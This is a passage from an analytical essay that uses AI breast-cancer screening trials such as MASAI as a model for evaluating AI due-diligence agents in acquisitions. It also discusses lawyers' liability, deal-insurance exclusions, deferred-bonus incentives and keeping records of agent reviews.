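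Even the narrower conclusion depended on some luck. If each group had recorded 93 interval cancers, the 95% interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33, and the trial would have failed to rule out a 20% increase even though the two methods had performed equally.

### Did finding more mean missing less?

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. An overseer who assumed that each extra cancer found would prevent one interval cancer would have predicted 17 interval cancers instead of 82. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI support. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm. In situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, made up 68 of the cancers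 found with AI support and 45 of those found without it.

The extra discoveries also explain most of the rise in sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If the AI-supported group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%. An agent's recall, the share of known problems it finds, can rise for the same reason. If the agent starts reporting small tax debts that no auditor would ever have pursued, its recall goes up even if it misses just as many of the debts that later cost buyers money.

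Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. The detection rate was a sensible safety check in MASAI because a sharp fall would have been a clear warning, but it was a much weaker guide to how many cancers would surface later.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) made a more direct forecast from old cases in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* They ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. In 83 cases, the system gave the top score and marked the right place, and radiologists could see at least slight signs of the cancer. That implied a possible 19.3% reduction in interval cancers, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. MASAI's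 range includes that figure but also includes no reduction, so five years of work did not settle whether the forecast was right.

Interval cancers are a proxy for what matters most, whether fewer women die. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls them a "very good surrogate measure" of breast cancer mortality. But Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

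### Other studies of late outcomes

Researchers can get late outcomes faster by running AI on old mammograms, much as a law firm could run an agent on old data rooms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. Google's system flagged 25% of the interval cancers, and its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are far below MASAI's, probably in part because a longer follow-up counts more cancers that appeared later. Anyone comparing the recall of two diligence agents would likewise have to follow both agents' deals for the same length of time.

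The system then ran alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system raised an alarm. A diligence agent that does well on old data rooms may need similar adjustment before a firm uses it on current deals.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI in place of one of the two readers, using mammograms from 50,000 women whose later health was known. Radiologists who settled the disputed cases, a stage called arbitration, correctly dismissed many of the AI's false alarms but also dismissed some correct warnings about cancers that appeared later. A lawyer could make the same mistake by deleting an agent's warning about unpaid California sales tax from a draft report. If the firm kept only the final report, it would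 later blame the agent for missing the debt.

AI can also help choose which clear results to check again. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial involving women with clear mammograms whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. In due diligence, a firm could use an agent to select the clean reports most likely to be wrong, then pay specialists to examine those companies more thoroughly. MRI works because it can show cancers that a mammogram cannot, so the specialists would need more than the same files, such as interviews with the target's staff.

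Some newer trials have only early results so far. cancer.fr (2026) summarises a Spanish trial in which no radiologist read the examinations that AI classified as low-risk. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but 14.8% more women had to return for further tests. England's EDITH trial has just begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Because the NHS screens women every three years, the last interval cancers may not appear until about 2032.

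### What acquisitions lack

MASAI's late results are useful because the trial had a comparison group, a fixed follow-up period, nearly complete records of outcomes and a single AI version. Each would be harder to arrange for acquisitions.

Random assignment gave MASAI two very similar groups. In the German study PRAIM, which covered more than 460,000 women, radiologists chose when to use AI (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real world implementation of AI*). A difference in results could therefore partly reflect which cases they chose. Buyers also choose how to review a target, and may pay for more human review when a deal worries them. Acquisitions vary much more than mammograms do, so even a randomised study should first group them by country, industry and size.

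Follow-up in MASAI had a natural end point in the next mammogram, which was due within two years for most women and can find cancers that have not yet caused symptoms. No one routinely re-examines a company after its purchase, so researchers would have to pay for this, at least on a random sample of deals. They would also need the buyers' cooperation, because a buyer can take a loss without disclosing it, whereas a cancer register receives a diagnosis whichever hospital makes it.

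MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0 throughout its 20 months of enrolment. This made it clear what the researchers had tested, but a newer version was available by the time they published the final result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among those that radiologists had found at screening, but went from 45.0% to 44.5% among interval cancers. A developer who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have seen clear progress, even though the update was no better at flagging the ones they had missed.

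MASAI's researchers planned to deal with such updates by storing the mammograms and testing later versions of the AI against the known outcomes. Diligence researchers would need to do the same with data rooms, since most commercial models would be retired before the claims arrived.

Losses also vary much more in size in acquisitions. MASAI's main result counts every interval cancer equally, although Gommers and colleagues separately report fewer large ones with AI support (38 compared with 48). If a diligence study measured total losses, one case like Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Autonomy could decide the result. Counting claims would avoid that but would give a small tax bill the same weight as a ruinous fraud. A reasonable compromise would be to count the claims above each of several thresholds, such as 1%, 5% and 20% of the purchase price.

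### Linking claims to the way each deal was reviewed

The closest feasible study would run through the companies that insure acquisitions. They already question buyers about their reviews before issuing a policy, and they hear about many of the problems that surface later. A basic version would need five steps:

1. When a buyer applies for a policy, the insurer records who reviewed each area, which AI model they used, and which files the agent opened.
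2. The buyer's lawyers preserve the data room and the diligence report.
3. The insurer records every claim notice for three years on general representations and six on taxes, whether or not it pays.
4. Specialists who know neither the review method nor the outcome examine the old data rooms, including some from deals without claims, and list what a competent reviewer should have reported.
5. An independent organisation combines several insurers' records and compares the methods.

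The fourth step separates missed issues from breaches that no reviewer could have found. It is expensive, so the specialists might have to examine only a sample.

Recording how each deal was reviewed would be much easier than assigning the review method at random, but would leave the problem that PRAIM had. Insurers could make random assignment more acceptable by paying for an additional AI review of half the deals, chosen at random, since every buyer would still get the usual human review. This would test whether an agent prevents claims, but not whether it can safely replace a lawyer. A firm that normally has two lawyers read each folder could test replacement, as MASAI did, by randomly selecting some deals in which only one lawyer reads the folders that the agent rates as low-risk.

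Claims on deal insurance are about 100 times as common as interval cancers, so the study could be much smaller than MASAI. If 18% of policies normally produce a claim, ruling out a 20% increase would take about 1,800 deals per group, which would probably require combining several insurers' records. Insurers may be reluctant to share those records, because knowing which reviews lead to fewer claims would help an insurer set prices. Lawyers may hesitate to preserve evidence of their own mistakes, and sellers may object to anyone keeping their files.

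Policies exclude problems the buyer knew about, which creates a less obvious obstacle. Suppose an agent warns of possible unpaid sales tax in every deal. If insurers respond by excluding sales tax, buyers can't claim for it, and the agent looks excellent even if most of its warnings were false. The study would therefore have to record exclusions and also ask buyers about losses on excluded matters.

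It may also be hard to keep a comparison group that doesn't use AI. If lawyers in that group use AI anyway, the two groups' results will become more alike. In a study designed to show that AI-supported review is not much worse, this could make a harmful method look safe.

If insurers enrolled deals throughout 2027 and 2028, the last general cover would expire at the end of 2031 and the last tax cover at the end of 2034. With a stopping rule like MASAI's, the organisers could end the study without waiting for the claims if AI-supported reviews found far fewer confirmed problems per deal than standard reviews did.

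## Law, insurance and contracts: who answers for a late error

A study run through insurers would not produce results until the 2030s. Until then, buyers, law firms and AI vendors will dispute late errors case by case, under rules that courts and insurers wrote mostly for human reviewers. Those rules determine who pays for an error, and so who has a reason to spend money preventing it.

### What lawyers owe their clients

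The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the Association's model rules. Under the opinion, lawyers who use generative AI must understand what the tool can and can't do, check its output, protect clients' information and charge reasonable fees. Firms must set policies on AI and train their staff. A lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

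The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In one example from the opinion, which is close to due diligence, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. A firm could do this and still miss the scale-maker's California sales tax, which no single summary would show.

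Breaking an ethics rule can lead to discipline, but a client who wants damages usually has to prove negligence. The client must also show that it lost money as a result, for instance because it would otherwise have negotiated $800,000 off the price. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that professionals in England are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, provided the practice withstands logical analysis. If most firms come to check an agent's work only by following its citations, a firm that did the same could cite that common practice in its defense. The client's best reply would be to cite the experiments in which people who checked a finished analysis missed serious errors.

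The fullest recent guidance is a legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. The statement doesn't bind courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier ones. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce thinks a professional who does not oversee an AI system's output "is likely to be found negligent". Professionals should also test a system before using it for clients and be able to explain broadly how it works. The taskforce thinks they could even be negligent for not using AI, as when a solicitor never tells a client in a large lawsuit that AI could help review the documents.

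No published ruling appears to concern a liability that an AI review missed. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), written by two litigators, warns that relying too heavily on AI in diligence could lead to claims after closing, but the court decisions it mentions are about invented citations. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *AI risks* describes an English case of that kind, in which lawyers filed material from their client without checking it and the court referred them to their regulator. An opponent or a judge can discover a fictitious case within days by looking it up. Courts have therefore dealt mostly with AI errors that surface quickly, and their rulings give little indication of how they would treat an omission that surfaces after three years.

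### Who can sue whom

Nobody can sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English law therefore treats an agent's mistakes differently from an employee's. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's negligence at work, but this "vicarious" liability doesn't extend to an AI tool. If a junior lawyer carelessly overlooks the California sales, the firm is liable even if it supervised that lawyer well. If an agent overlooks them, the client has to show that the firm itself was at fault, perhaps by choosing an unsuitable agent or checking it badly.

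A firm that tested and supervised its agent properly might therefore owe nothing for an error it would have had to pay for if a person had made it. The taskforce recognises "non-delegable" duties, which make an organisation liable for an AI error even if it wasn't negligent, but its examples are employers and hospitals. A buyer could close this gap with a contract in which the firm accepts liability for the agent's work as if an employee had done it.

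The buyer's claim against the company that made the agent is weaker. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the taskforce's view that the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for users to detect. A buyer might argue that a diligence vendor knew this from published benchmarks. However, the taskforce's example is a tool for reading medical scans, where errors injure people. For purely financial losses, a claimant without a contract generally has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The company that built the underlying general-purpose model is even further removed from the buyer.

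The law firm has a contract with its vendor, but software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $150,000 a year and loses an $800,000 claim can recover at most about $150,000. It may recover less if it ignored the vendor's warnings, since a court can reduce damages for the claimant's own fault. A&O Shearman call the companies between the model developer and the final customer the "squeezed middle". Law firms can't easily pass the risk to clients either. American ethics rules forbid lawyers from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent advice about the limit. English solicitors may cap their liability, but not below the minimum insurance their regulator requires.

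An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). Purchase agreements typically require the deal insurer to give up that right against the seller. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of R&W Insurance Policy Clause in Contracts* also protects the seller's advisers, while another, in Law Insider's *Representation and Warranty Policy*, makes an exception for actual fraud. Neither clause mentions the buyer's lawyers, so an insurer that has paid for the scale-maker's debt could in principle sue the firm whose agent missed it, although many US states restrict the transfer of malpractice claims.

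Fraud exposes more people to lawsuits. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026) explain in *A Survey of Delaware Case Law on Post-Closing Claims* that a seller cannot cap its liability for deliberate lies in the contract under Delaware law, which governs many American deals. The buyer can also sue people, including managers and advisers, who knew that a representation was false, even if they never signed the agreement. Damages can be much larger than the immediate loss. If the buyer set the price at six times annual earnings, and the seller hid that customers worth $1 million a year in earnings had left, the court may award about $6 million.

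### What insurers have put in writing

The broadest written term is the "absolute" AI exclusion. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the US insurer Berkley's wording for three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professionals' mistakes. Hopkins (2026) presented nearly identical specimen wording to insurers at Lloyd's of London in *AI and Policy Wordings*. The wording removes cover for any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", and for claims about a policyholder's inadequate AI policies or training.

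A malpractice policy with this exclusion would not cover the law firm if its agent missed the California debt. Because of the words "any person," the insurer could also try to refuse a claim if a misleading sales summary that the seller had prepared with AI caused a human reviewer to miss the debt. The exclusion also specifically applies to a failure to detect content that someone else created with AI.

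The written terms of deal insurance focus less on how the buyer did its review. The declarations in Mosaic's *Buyer-Side Representations and Warranties Insurance Policy* set the insurers' shares, the limit, the retention and the length of cover, and none of these varies with whether a person or an AI agent read the documents. The exclusion most likely to matter is for problems the deal team knew about. Woodruff Sawyer, a broker, explains that it depends on what a few named team members know, and that they confirm at signing and closing that they know of no breach.

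An agent complicates that exclusion. Suppose it writes "California shipments, no return seen" in a working note that no human opens. The named people did not know, so the policy should pay. But National Law Review reports that insurers begin a claim by asking whether the buyer knew or should have known, and that they search the data room and diligence memos for mentions of the problem. An agent's notes would give them thousands more pages to search. Buyers could avoid much of this dispute by asking for a term saying that an AI system's records count as a team member's knowledge only if that person read them.

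### What insurers and brokers say they accept

The most specific account of human review comes from a broker, not from policy wording. Marsh's *Utilising AI in Due Diligence for W&I insurance* (W&I, or warranty and indemnity, is the British name for deal insurance) reports that insurers accept AI-assisted reviews if lawyers check the output and stand behind the final report. They will not support a review that no human has checked. For a company with thousands of similar contracts, Marsh recommends this procedure:

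1. Lawyers read the standard contract.
2. The AI system compares every contract with it and reports the differences.
3. Lawyers check a sample of the results.
4. If they find an error, they enlarge the sample until they can tell whether it was isolated. If it wasn't, they correct the system, run the whole review again and take a new sample.

Insurers once accepted a 1% sample of about 10,000 tenancy agreements. If lawyers checked 100 agreements at random and found no errors, the rest could still include nearly 300 with errors, at 95% confidence. That may be tolerable when each error concerns one tenant's rent, but a firm should not apply the same percentage to a tax folder, where a single mistake can cost $800,000. Marsh expects insurers to ask more questions about who uses AI and under what controls.

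Insurers seem more worried about AI inside the company being bought than about AI in the buyer's review. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) predicts that insurers will question the target company's AI systems more closely and may exclude them from coverage, especially if the diligence on them is incomplete.

Malpractice insurers' position is less settled. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over coverage. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* reports that several insurers with an AI exclusion available say they have no current plans to apply it. Claims have begun to appear, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026).

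Insurers also disagree about which kinds of failure they cover. Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market* (2025) introduced a study of these policies, and Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan summarise that study. An insurer may cover a lawyer who fails to notice an AI error, but not a fault in the firm's software. If an agent misses a debt and the lawyer approves its report, the resulting loss involves both failures.

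Human reviewers repeat mistakes, but one agent can repeat the same mistake across a whole firm, and the firm's share of the loss can then depend on whether its insurer counts one claim or many. Suppose an agent overlooks an $800,000 debt in each of 30 deals, for a total of $24 million, and the firm's policy pays up to $10 million per claim above a $100,000 deductible. If the insurer treats the errors as 30 claims, the firm pays 30 deductibles, or $3 million, assuming the policy has no overall limit. If the insurer treats them as one claim, the firm pays $14 million.

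Francis-Pike and colleagues report that underwriters have started asking firms about acceptable-use policies, training and human review. Hopkins suggests further questions, such as who checks the output, what qualifications they have, and how the firm's contracts divide the risk. None of these questions covers the share of deliberately planted issues that the agent finds. Insurers would learn more about the chance of a missed debt from that figure than from a policy document. They have little other evidence. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data on AI.

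### Paying for quality that shows late

An escrow is the usual way to make someone wait for money until the truth is clearer. Dhanawade and colleagues list two alternatives: a holdback, in which the buyer itself keeps part of the price, and a promissory note, which defers payment. All three give the seller a reason to disclose problems. If the scale-maker's owner suspects an $800,000 tax debt and has 10% of the $40 million price in escrow, the owner could lose the full $800,000. With the 0.5% escrow common in insured deals, the owner could lose at most $200,000. In Financier Worldwide's *Managing transactional risk* (2026), the underwriter Hilary Weiss questions whether sellers with so little at stake disclose as carefully as those in uninsured deals would.

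An escrow doesn't reward the buyer's advisers for a careful review. The economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp studied that kind of problem in *Only Time Will Tell* (2021). In their model, a worker takes a hidden action, and signals about its quality arrive over time. Waiting gives the employer better information, so a smaller bonus can motivate the same effort. But the worker is more impatient than the employer and wants more money for waiting. The best payment date balances the benefit of better information against the extra pay for the delay.

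Suppose careful checking costs a law firm $10,000 that the client can't observe, and lowers the chance of an eventual $800,000 claim from 20% to 10%. The client promises a bonus B after t years if no claim has arrived. Let S(t) be the share of eventual claims that have arrived by then: 49% after one year and 76% after two, as in Aon's data, and, by assumption, 95% after three and 100% after six. A careless firm is more likely to lose the bonus, by 0.10 × S(t). If the firm discounts future money at 15% a year, the bonus is large enough to make care worthwhile when

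B × 0.10 × S(t) / 1.15ᵗ ≥ $10,000

The client discounts at 5%. Its expected costs in today's money are:

| Bonus date | Bonus needed | Cost if the bonus comes on top of the normal fee | Cost of waiting if the client holds the bonus back from the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $235,000 | $213,000 | $18,000 |
| 2 years | $174,000 | $146,000 | $24,000 |
| 3 years | $160,000 | $125,000 | $30,000 |
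| 6 years | $231,000 | $155,000 | $65,000 |

If the bonus is extra money, the best time to pay it is at three years. Before then, too few claims have arrived to distinguish careful firms from careless ones. Waiting longer would reduce the bonus's value to the firm by more than the extra information is worth. For a firm short of cash that discounted future money at 40%, two years would be better.

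Even the cheapest extra bonus costs $125,000, while care saves the client only $80,000 on average (10% of $800,000). The client would do better to hold back part of a fee it was going to pay anyway and add just enough to compensate the firm for waiting. If the fee is at least about $200,000, the cheapest option is to pay the held-back part after one year, for a total cost of $28,000, including $10,000 for the checking. This agrees with the economists' finding that the best delay is shorter when the worker must be paid a lot anyway.

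In a clawback, the client pays at once and can demand the money back if a claim arrives. Because the firm doesn't have to wait for payment, the client can watch for errors for much longer. But the client may not be able to collect, since after six years the firm may have closed or the partner retired. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) found that requiring employers to defer bankers' pay for a moderate period sometimes increases care, but that very long delays reduce it, because employers respond by changing the rest of the contract.

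Acquisition advisers rarely seem to accept either arrangement. One objection is that a bonus for avoiding claims rewards a firm for warning about everything, so the client would also have to count false alarms.

### An agent has no pay to lose

Deferred pay works on people because they expect the payment and change their behaviour to get it. An AI agent isn't paid, and the developer has probably retired the model by the time a claim arrives. Training takes the place of pay, but it also needs timely feedback. As in the economists' trade-off, waiting still gives better information. For AI, the drawback is that the feedback may arrive too late to use, rather than that an impatient agent must be compensated for the delay.

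The financial incentives fall on the law firm, which chooses the agent and decides how many hours lawyers spend checking it, and on the vendor, which decides how to train and test it. Deferred pay could work better for a vendor than for a law firm, because the vendor's agent reviews many deals. Over 1,000 reviews with the same probabilities as before, a careful vendor should have about 49 claims after one year and a careless one about 98. If clients agreed to pay a joint bonus for fewer than 70 claims, chance would lead to the wrong outcome well under 1% of the time. The vendor would need a bonus of about $11,500 per review to justify spending $10,000 on each, compared with the $235,000 a firm needs for a single deal.

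This assumes that the vendor chooses one level of quality for every review, which is realistic if every client uses the same agent. It also assumes that claims are independent, but the underwriter Garry Gordon observes in Financier Worldwide's discussion that buyers claim more when the market for companies is slow, partly because they regret purchases they can't resell. A vendor could lose its bonus because of a slow market unless the contract compared its claim rate with the rate for other reviews from the same period. Insurers are best placed to run such a scheme because they already see claims from many buyers.

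### Will liability make firms careful?

Those who expect liability to discipline firms can point to several parties with money at risk. The underwriter Timothy Grosso notes in the same discussion that deal insurance usually covers only about 10% of the purchase price, so a buyer still bears the rest of a very large loss. Insurers remember buyers who did superficial reviews and may charge them more or refuse to cover them. Professional firms also have reputations to protect. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports that Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of a government contract worth A$440,000 over a report with apparent AI errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

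But those errors were visible to anyone who looked up the references. The incentive to prevent a hidden omission is much weaker, as the law firm's own calculation shows. Careful checking costs it $10,000 and saves the client $80,000 on average. If the firm had to pay for every loss, it would gladly do the checking. Each of three ordinary facts weakens that reason:

- **Many clients never recover from their lawyers.** Fear of liability justifies the checking only if the client would recover in more than one case in eight ($10,000/$80,000).
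- **Payment comes late.** If the firm pays three years later and discounts at 15%, that threshold rises to about one in five.
- **Insurance pays most of the claim.** With a $100,000 deductible, the checking saves the firm at most $10,000, or about $6,600 in today's money. Liability alone then never justifies it.

The malpractice insurer could restore the incentive to be careful by charging careful firms less, but only if it can identify them before claims arrive. A vendor with a liability cap has even less to lose from each error.

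Clients may also tolerate shortcuts. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes how venture capital funds sometimes trust a start-up because other well-known investors have backed it, instead of checking for themselves. This can be rational for a fund that owns enough companies to absorb a few failures, although employees and customers may suffer. A private equity firm that makes dozens of insured purchases could similarly accept a cheap AI review that a family buying one company should not.

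Liability will probably make firms adopt precautions that a court or insurer can easily verify, such as written policies and a lawyer's signature. It is less likely to make them pay for finding omissions that may never surface. A client that wants firms to look for these omissions should specify how in the contract, for instance by requiring a test with planted issues or a second review of the tax records, and confirm before closing that the work was done.

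### Records that can explain an error years later

When a debt surfaces, the people arguing over it have to reconstruct a review that ended years earlier. Marc Sherman, who investigates deal-insurance claims, says in Financier Worldwide's discussion that buyers often reply to requests for old accounting records by saying that nobody can find them or that they never existed. For an AI-assisted review, these records matter most:

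| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and software | Which system did the work |
| Instructions and checklists | Whether anyone asked about sales to other states |
| A copy of the data room, with the date each file arrived | Whether the problem was there to find |
| Files the agent opened, its searches and their results | Whether it never saw the shipping records or failed to connect them with the tax returns |
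| The agent's drafts and every human edit | Whether a lawyer deleted a correct warning |
| Questions to the seller, with answers and refusals | Whether the seller hid the problem |

The firm has to save a record of what the agent did, as well as the model version and settings, because it may be unable to run the old model again, and the same model can give different answers to the same request.

Legal retention duties cover little of the evidence a firm may need when an error surfaces late. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to keep records of clients' money for five years after the work ends, but set no general period for the rest of the file. English money-laundering rules require firms to keep identity checks and transaction records for five years, but these need not include an agent's searches. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems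 to keep logs for at least six months, but company due diligence is not on its list of high-risk uses. Tax claims under deal insurance can arrive after six years, so a firm that keeps only what these rules require could lose the most useful evidence before it needs it.

Confidentiality gives firms a reason to delete more, although many agreements with sellers let advisers keep one copy of the files for legal purposes. European data-protection law forbids keeping personal information longer than necessary, and data rooms contain employees' contracts and pay details. Law firms often ask AI vendors not to store their requests. This protects clients, but the firm must then keep its own log because the vendor won't have one.

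A firm may also fear that its log will help the other side, by proving that the agent opened the shipping spreadsheet or by giving the deal insurer evidence of what the buyer knew. But deleting the log is also risky. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce's view is that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records made the facts uncertain.

One compromise is to have an independent custodian store the encrypted data room and log, release them only for a claim or an agreed audit, and delete them when the last insurance policy expires. The buyer, seller, law firm and insurer would have to agree to this before closing, when none of them yet knows whom the records will help.
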